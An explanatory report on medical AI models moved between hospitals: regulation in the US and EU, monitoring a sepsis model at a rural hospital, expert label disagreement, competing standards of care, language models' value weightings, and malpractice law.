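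### What the FDA regulates

A 2016 US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, which the FDA explains in its 2026 guidance:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
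- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA counts software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device, partly because staff have too little time to review the reasons for an alert. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when people have to act quickly.

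The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software replaced 2022 guidance that critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, had considered too strict, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026). The FDA still expects software to offer more than one option in most cases. But it no longer intends to enforce device rules when software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors at different hospitals may disagree about whether only one option is appropriate, so a developer could in good faith present its own hospital's preference as the only choice.

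The fourth condition is the most relevant to the problem of borrowed norms. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients. It also recommends that developers report validation results and identify groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. In one FDA example, a developer used 100,000 cases from 10 sites to train software for following up mammograms. The software still counts as a device, partly because the developer did not disclose details such as the number of cases from each site and the patients' ethnicity.

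Software that ranks cancer drugs can fall outside device regulation if doctors can see which studies determined the ranking. Watson for Oncology would probably have failed this condition because, although it showed doctors studies, its ranking depended on training cases they could not see.

Disclosure leaves clinicians with the hardest judgment, which is how well a model will work for their own patients. A doctor who reads that a model was trained on data from three academic centers can suspect a poor fit, but cannot work out how many cases the model will miss. The FDA's guidance is also nonbinding, and the agency accepts other ways of meeting the legal conditions.

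### Disclosure rules for health records

In December 2023, the US federal health IT office issued a separate rule, HTI-1, for companies whose health record software has federal certification. Since January 2025, these companies have had to give users a standard set of facts about each predictive model they supply, including its training data, external validation and measured performance. The rule sets no minimum performance and does not require a test at the buyer's hospital. It also does not cover a company that sells a model directly to hospitals and has no certified product.

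In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these disclosure requirements in HTI-5, a broader deregulatory rule. A hospital that buys a model in late 2026 should check whether the requirements still apply, and could require the same disclosures in its contract either way. Removing the requirements would save developers paperwork, but small hospitals would lose the most, because they have the least power to demand this information and the fewest patients on whom to test the model themselves.

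### The European Union

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that takes into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as its intended purpose requires. "Behavioral" could plausibly include doctors' habits, such as how readily they order blood cultures. On that reading, a developer selling a sepsis model in Berlin would need some justification for training it only on data from Boston.

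The developer must test the tool for its intended setting, but also defines that setting. If it is "European hospitals", data from a few large hospitals might be enough, even if the tool is also used in a small hospital in rural Romania. Hospitals must monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents, but the Act does not explicitly require each hospital to run its own validation before it starts using a system.

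None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage. It postponed them to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Sellers of AI medical devices must already meet the EU's medical device rules.

### Voluntary guidance

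The most direct advice to hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations recommend that hospitals check whether a tool's data represents the patients they serve, and keep monitoring the tool's quality after they start using it. The Joint Commission has also drawn up certification rules, which Garewal (2026) covers in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*.

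The World Health Organization has warned since 2021 that systems trained mainly on data from people in high-income countries may work poorly elsewhere. Its 2023 advice to regulators emphasizes external validation and a clear statement of intended use. The advice matters most in countries whose regulators have few staff to review medical software, but the WHO cannot require sellers or hospitals to test a tool.

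### A sepsis model at a rural hospital

Suppose an independent rural hospital in the US has 5,000 emergency visits and 100 sepsis cases a year. Its record vendor sells it a sepsis model trained at three academic centers, and the model performs as it did in the earlier calculation.

The vendor has to provide the most evidence. The model sends sepsis alerts, so it is a device under the FDA's guidance, and the hospital should ask whether the FDA has cleared it and for which patients. Clearance would be evidence about the model in general, not about how it performs at this hospital. If the disclosure rule still applies, the vendor must also describe the training data and any outside tests. The hospital would probably learn that the training patients were sicker than its own, but it could not tell from this whether to expect worse results, because the first Epic model did better at hospitals with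 less severely ill patients.

None of the rules described here requires the hospital to test the model before using it. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer, but someone first has to suspect the device.

Staff would notice too many false alarms within days, but missed cases are much harder to notice. The model misses 40 patients a year, and a doctor who treats one of them sees only a patient whose sepsis was hard to recognize. Some of the sickest patients will move to a larger hospital, where another team makes the diagnosis. Checking random records wouldn't help much, because only about 1 in 105 unflagged patients has sepsis.

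A technical fault could also go unnoticed. Suppose a change in the laboratory's software stops blood results from reaching the model, and alerts fall from about 15 a week to 5. The nurses might welcome fewer alerts and not suspect a fault. An automatic count of weekly alerts and blank inputs would reveal it, without anyone having to decide who had sepsis. The vendor could run this count for all its customers.

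To look for missed cases, a nurse could start with the roughly eight patients a month who were diagnosed with sepsis, including those who moved elsewhere, and check whether an alert came before treatment. A model that normally catches 60% of cases would miss all eight in fewer than 1 in 1,000 months, so a complete failure would soon be obvious. A moderate decline could still take years to confirm, and the nurse would never find patients whose sepsis nobody diagnosed.

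Rural hospitals may soon have many more tools to check. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program is about to bring new AI products to rural areas, despite little evidence that they improve access to care or patients' health there. *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026) describes the work of an Oklahoma researcher who wants investment in hospitals that cannot afford to evaluate AI and introduce it safely. Checking eight records a month would cost little, but the hospital would have to give someone time to do it.

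## Whose standard of care a model should follow

A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The obvious standard is what its own doctors would do, but they may disagree with each other.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow, in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven intensive care consultants (senior specialists) read the same 60 hourly patient records and graded how ill each patient was, from A (fairly stable) to E (severe instability of the heart and circulation). Each record gave only six facts: the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, and the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and inhaled oxygen level. Even on this simple task, agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss's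 kappa of 0.38. Fleiss's kappa corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters.

One consultant gave 2 of the 60 records a C and 6 an E, while another gave 22 a C and only 1 an E. They had different standards, and neither seems to have graded carelessly, because a model trained on either one's grades could reproduce them fairly well.

The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Pairs of models agreed little more than by chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Agreement among all 11 was lower for patients about to leave (0.17) than for those about to die (0.27).

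These figures probably overstate how much the consultants themselves would have disagreed about the Swiss patients. Sixty records are very little training data, so two models trained on the same consultant's grades for different records might also disagree. A consultant at the bedside also has far more information than six numbers. In a further test, the researchers combined five hours of readings and no longer required the extreme grades A and E. Agreement then rose to 0.58 for patients who died but only to 0.29 for those who left alive.

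When experts disagree, a common remedy is to train one model on the grade that most of them chose. A model trained on the votes of all 11 consultants classified only 25% of the Swiss records correctly, counting A as correct for patients who left alive and E for those who died. When the researchers counted only the votes of consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well, accuracy rose to 44%, higher than that of almost every individual consultant's model. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking each expert's consistency before looking for a consensus. This would remove erratic labels, but a consultant who consistently applied a mistaken rule would pass the check.

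The researchers also doubt that hospitals can rely on a "super expert" to settle disagreements. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the data were anonymous and they did not know who was most senior. The study does show that "local practice" at this hospital would mean different things depending on which consultants supplied the labels. A developer could instead take the standard from a leading center, guidelines, patients' outcomes or the patient.

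### The leading center

Andrew Seidman defended Watson's bias toward Memorial Sloan Kettering, arguing that doctors who rarely see a cancer should be able to draw on the experience of those who see it often. In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*, Price (2019) calls this hope the democratization of expertise. It has some support in research Price cites, which found lower death rates at US teaching hospitals for a range of common conditions.

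Developers have other reasons to train on data from leading hospitals. These hospitals have the best-organized records, and their names help sell the product. Price, a law professor, adds that such data may reassure regulators and insurers and help a developer argue in court that it took due care. So better data from ordinary hospitals might not be enough to change what developers do.

Price objects that the best treatment depends on who delivers it. Memorial Sloan Kettering can give chemotherapy with potentially fatal side effects because its specialist nurses will notice problems early. Suppose that a strong treatment controls a cancer in 55% of patients who survive its side effects, and a milder one in 50%. The milder treatment kills 1% of patients anywhere. The strong one kills 2% at the leading center but 15% at a small hospital that cannot monitor patients closely. At the center, the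 strong treatment succeeds in 0.98 × 55% ≈ 54% of patients and the milder one in 0.99 × 50% ≈ 50%. At the small hospital, the milder treatment still succeeds in about 50%, but the strong one succeeds in only 0.85 × 55% ≈ 47%. A model trained only on the center's records could not learn that the milder treatment is better at the small hospital.

A surgeon removing what looked like an inflamed gallbladder may find signs of cancer. An expert team with the right instruments can remove the cancer at once. At a hospital without them, it may be safer to stop and refer the patient, because tearing the gallbladder could spread cancer through the abdomen.

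Price considers this kind of advice more dangerous than a recommendation for a drug the hospital doesn't have, which doctors can ignore. He also expects higher costs, because leading hospitals treat patients more intensively. If a model keeps recommending PET scans, a community hospital may eventually buy a scanner, whether or not its patients need one.

Price could not yet point to a case in which this had happened. The Watson studies partly support the concern. Doctors in Bangkok and Shanghai found some of the chemotherapy it recommended too aggressive for older patients, but they were specialists and could reject it. Price doubts that doctors can always be relied on to do so. They may not know which option is better, they may defer to the software, and they may lose the skill to judge it over time. The places that need the software most, such as the Mongolian hospital without an oncologist,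 may have no specialist.

### Local practice

A tool that learns from local doctors is unlikely to recommend a drug they can't get or an operation they can't perform, because their decisions already reflect the hospital's staff, budget and usual patients. Gaulin describes a newer proposal, "context switching", which aims to help one system adapt to many settings, in *Harvard Researchers Warn Contextual Errors May Limit Medical AI Across Clinical Settings*.

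But many local habits have nothing to do with local conditions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment to be the strongest predictor of regional differences in health spending, ahead of patients' preferences and financial incentives. A model trained on a region's records will learn both those beliefs and the real constraints, and the records don't distinguish between them.

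Payment systems can also shape the records. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A tool shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI, while an insurer's tool recommends waiting and physical therapy. Doctors could defend either plan, but the man would not know that the payment system had influenced the advice.

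Local practice is a good guide to what a hospital can do but a much weaker guide to which of the possible treatments is best.

### National and international guidelines

Guideline committees usually publish the evidence behind their recommendations, so a doctor who disagrees with one can find out why the committee made it. Nobody could trace the reasons behind Watson's training cases this way. A national committee can also take the country's budget into account, and a hospital can check whether its software follows the latest edition of the guideline.

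Guidelines leave many decisions open. At Gachon Gil, Watson and the tumor board nearly always followed the same US guidelines but often recommended different treatments. Guidelines also tend to cover one disease at a time, so a patient with lung cancer, tuberculosis and failing kidneys may need a plan that departs from every relevant guideline.

An international guideline would let a developer sell the same advice everywhere, but it cannot reflect each country's drugs and clinics. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether a language model serves people better by giving the same medical answers in every language or by adapting them to the local culture. For now, a national guideline is the best default where a good one exists, mainly because doctors can see its mistakes and argue about them.

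### Measured outcomes

Doctors at leading centers, local doctors and guideline writers can all be wrong at the same time. In the 1980s, doctors often gave certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths. A tool that agreed with those doctors would have given dangerous advice, and only evidence about patient outcomes could have revealed the error.

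Such evidence is scarce, because randomized trials are expensive and old records rarely show what would have happened under a different treatment. Results also vary by hospital, as with the strong chemotherapy. Someone also has to choose which outcome matters. Leaving intensive care alive, one of the two outcomes in the Glasgow study, depends partly on a doctor's decision and on whether another ward has a free bed. Even death can depend on doctors' judgment, since many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment.

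### The patient's own values

The best reason to let a patient's values decide between reasonable treatments is that the patient has to live with the result. Yu and colleagues argue that medicine already has tools for this. One is decision analysis, which separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how much a person values that outcome.

The standard gamble is one way to measure utility. Suppose a man with bladder cancer is asked to imagine choosing between living for ten years without a bladder and taking a gamble with probability p of ten years in good health and probability 1 − p of immediate death. If he finds the two equally attractive when p is 0.9, his utility for life without a bladder is 0.9, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for good health.

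Suppose that removing his bladder gives him a 60% chance of surviving the cancer, and a treatment that preserves it gives him 50%. Surgery is worth 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 to him and the other treatment 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, so he should choose surgery. For a man whose utility for life without a bladder is 0.7, surgery is worth only 0.42, so he should keep his bladder. If a program like Watson gives surgery the same color for both men, it will be wrong for at least one of them.

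These interviews take time, and the answers can change with the wording of the questions. Health systems therefore often use averages from population surveys. Yu and colleagues point out that an individual's utility may differ from the group's, so an average can override a patient's wishes, as a borrowed guideline can. They leave open whose values should govern a medical model. One patient's values can't determine how a hospital should divide a limited budget among patients.

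Language models could make it easier to take a patient's wishes into account, since a doctor can type them in. Basu tested this with four models and two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as a wish for quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 on this scale, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, so the choice of model could matter more than what the patient said.

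This was a small pilot, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice. A small shift could also be right when the medical facts leave little room for choice. But a doctor should not take a sentence about respecting the patient's wishes as evidence that those wishes changed the plan.

Chandak and colleagues compared the priorities of 12 language models with those of 25 US physicians. A language model drafted dilemmas from published clinical cases, and physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts and kept 50, editing about half of those. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options, with tags for how each option affects four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The researchers then estimated how much weight each model or physician gave to each value:

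log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J.

Each Δ measures how much better option 1 serves that value than option 2, and each w is the weight that best explains the choices. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of most individual physicians.

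In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Yet a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Each physician answered only once and might also have been consistent, so this does not show that models are more rigid than doctors. The concern is that a health system using one model everywhere would give all its patients advice based on the same priorities, whereas patients who see different doctors meet a range of views.

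The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic centers. The exact weights are uncertain. When eight physicians retagged the options without seeing the original tags, the top value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable.

A paper led by Isaac Kohane proposes labels that disclose a tool's values, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* Developers would test each tool on a library of dilemmas and report whether it tends, for example, toward aggressive treatment. The labels could help a hospital choose between models but are less likely to help a busy doctor. Price notes that doctors often use drugs and devices in ways their labels don't cover.

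### A cancer drug that insurance does not cover

Suppose a woman has breast cancer that has spread. The leading center's first-choice treatment controls this cancer for a median of 24 months, and the best treatment her insurance covers controls it for a median of 15. The first-choice treatment is legally available and her hospital can give it safely, but it would cost her $3,000 a month, and she has $18,000 in savings. What should the software show her oncologist?

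If a leading center prefers an expensive drug, a tool that follows its standard of care would rank that drug first. The ranking would be medically sound but poor advice for a patient who would run out of money after six months. A speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue* similarly said that guideline recommendations fail when patients can't get the treatment.

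A tool trained on local practice would probably leave the drug out, because local doctors rarely prescribe it. The list would then be short and practical. But the woman might have relatives who could help pay for the drug, or she might qualify for a trial or a manufacturer's discount. If her oncologist relied on the list, she might never hear about the drug. The hospital would also lose a simple way to count how many patients would benefit if insurance covered the drug.

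If the software ranks the drug lower as a compromise, an oncologist who sees it marked in amber cannot tell whether it works less well or merely costs too much. A guideline that takes price into account can create the same confusion if the software shows only the guideline's conclusion.

The best solution is to list the covered treatment first and show the other drug separately, marked "not covered", with its expected benefit and its price. The oncologist can then discuss that drug with the woman if it might be a realistic option. Coverage should be a separate entry that the hospital can change in a day. Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy in South Korea after insurance there began to pay for newer drugs, and a separate entry would have made that mistake easier to fix.

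Showing the drug may distress patients who can't pay, and it may pressure hospitals to spend more, as with Price's PET scanner. If the extra benefit were two weeks instead of nine months, leaving the drug out would be easier to defend. If the hospital could not give the drug safely, the software should advise against it there and suggest a referral.

### What malpractice law expects of the doctor

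A doctor who follows or rejects advice from a model trained elsewhere may have to defend that choice in court. American courts once judged doctors mainly by local practice. In *Small v. Howard* (1880), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a village doctor needed only the skill of ordinary doctors in similar places. This locality rule made sense when country doctors had little access to new knowledge, but it also protected poor local practice.

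The same court abandoned the rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anesthesiologist in New Bedford had given a woman 8 milligrams of a spinal anesthetic during childbirth, and she later had lasting weakness in one leg. There was evidence that 8 milligrams was customary in New Bedford, while other doctors testified that good practice required 5 or less. New Bedford is only about 50 miles from Boston. The court decided that juries should compare a doctor with the average qualified practitioner and may consider the resources available to the doctor.

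Most US states have moved in this direction, although some, including Tennessee and Idaho, still refer to the doctor's own or a similar community. The modern rule fits Price's argument well. A doctor can reject New York's chemotherapy because the hospital lacks the nurses to give it safely, but local custom alone is a much weaker defense. If the patient needs treatment the hospital can't provide, the doctor may have to refer them elsewhere.

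English law allows for disagreement among competent doctors. John Bolam broke his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital, where doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time were divided about using relaxants. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and the hospital won.

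In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may reject expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis, including an analysis of risks and benefits. A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and they accepted the opinion of the hospital's experts in this case.

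*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is a Scottish case whose rule also applies in England. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not tell her about a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, partly because many women would then ask for a cesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

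Courts developed these rules for advice from people and books, so applying them to software involves some guesswork.

| Rule | Doctor who follows imported advice | Doctor who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Locality rule | At risk if local doctors would have acted differently | Fairly safe if local doctors would have done the same |
| National standard | Has to show that the advice was competent care with the hospital's resources | Can point to missing staff or drugs, but not to habit alone |
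| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* | Needs support from responsible doctors and a logical reason | Needs the same |
| *Montgomery* | Has to discuss material risks and reasonable alternatives, perhaps including the usual local treatment | Has the same duty, which may include mentioning the software's choice |

Under *Bolam*, New York specialists' approval of a treatment might help an English doctor, but only if they would approve of it at a hospital like the doctor's own. "The software recommended it" would be a poor answer to *Bolitho* because it gives no reason a judge could examine. A doctor who used Watson could cite the articles it displayed, but those articles did not determine its recommendation.

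*Montgomery* is the most relevant to the woman with breast cancer. Her doctor may have to mention the drug that insurance doesn't cover if it is a reasonable alternative. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), however, the Supreme Court held that professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. The patient then chooses among those alternatives according to her values. A tool that leaves an option out can influence which alternatives the doctor considers reasonable without the doctor noticing.

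These rules apply to the individual doctor, who often cannot check the software. *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2023) proposes making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises, partly because the performance of medical AI varies so much from place to place. Liability would shift to a developer that withheld the information a hospital needs to adapt and monitor a tool. This would place responsibility on organizations that can test software, although a small hospital might still struggle to test it well.

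### Sharing the estimate and leaving the decision

One compromise is to share software that only estimates the probability of an outcome, and let the hospital and patient choose the treatment threshold and the options. This follows Yu and colleagues, who use decision analysis to separate probabilities from utilities. The compromise works well for ADNEX, because whether an ovarian tumor is malignant does not depend on a hospital's budget or habits.

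Moving a model's cutoff is not enough to adapt it to another hospital when the label it predicts already contains a judgment. Suppose a developer used the Glasgow grades to estimate a patient's "risk of severe instability". The model would estimate the probability that a particular consultant would grade the patient E. On the Swiss records, the model trained on one consultant's grades put 11.2% of patients in grade E, and the model trained on another's put only 1.5% there. The consultants also relied on different measurements when deciding who was stable, with one giving most weight to a blood pressure drug and another to the amount of oxygen. Their models would therefore rank some patients in a different order, which a new cutoff would not change.

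Sepsis labels that depend on antibiotic orders contain a judgment, as does medical cost when it is used to measure need. Even a label that looks like a plain fact, such as death, can contain one. Suppose 100 patients have a severe brain injury, and 40 would survive with full treatment. Doctors at one hospital think the injury is hopeless and soon stop treating 90 of them, who all die. Of the 10 who get full treatment, 4 survive. The hospital's records then show a 96% death rate, and a model trained on them will predict a 96% risk of death for similar patients.

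A second hospital might decide, after careful discussion with families, to stop treatment only when the risk of death is above 90%. If it uses this model, it will stop treating patients who have a 40% chance of survival, because the model's risk estimates already reflect the first hospital's judgment. As with the sepsis labels, a test on the first hospital's later patients would not reveal the problem.

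Developers can avoid some of this by choosing labels that depend less on doctors' decisions, and by stating what treatment the patients received. Where the label has to be an opinion, the software should present it as one. A tool built from the Glasgow grades could report that 7 of 11 consultants' models classified a patient as unstable, which would show disagreements that a majority vote hides.

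Risk estimates also leave the hardest step, deciding what to do, to the user. A cancer center can turn "30% risk of recurrence" into a plan, but a generalist in a hospital without an oncologist may need a recommendation. For such hospitals, the software could add a default from the national guideline, show the risk threshold it uses, and let the hospital change that threshold.
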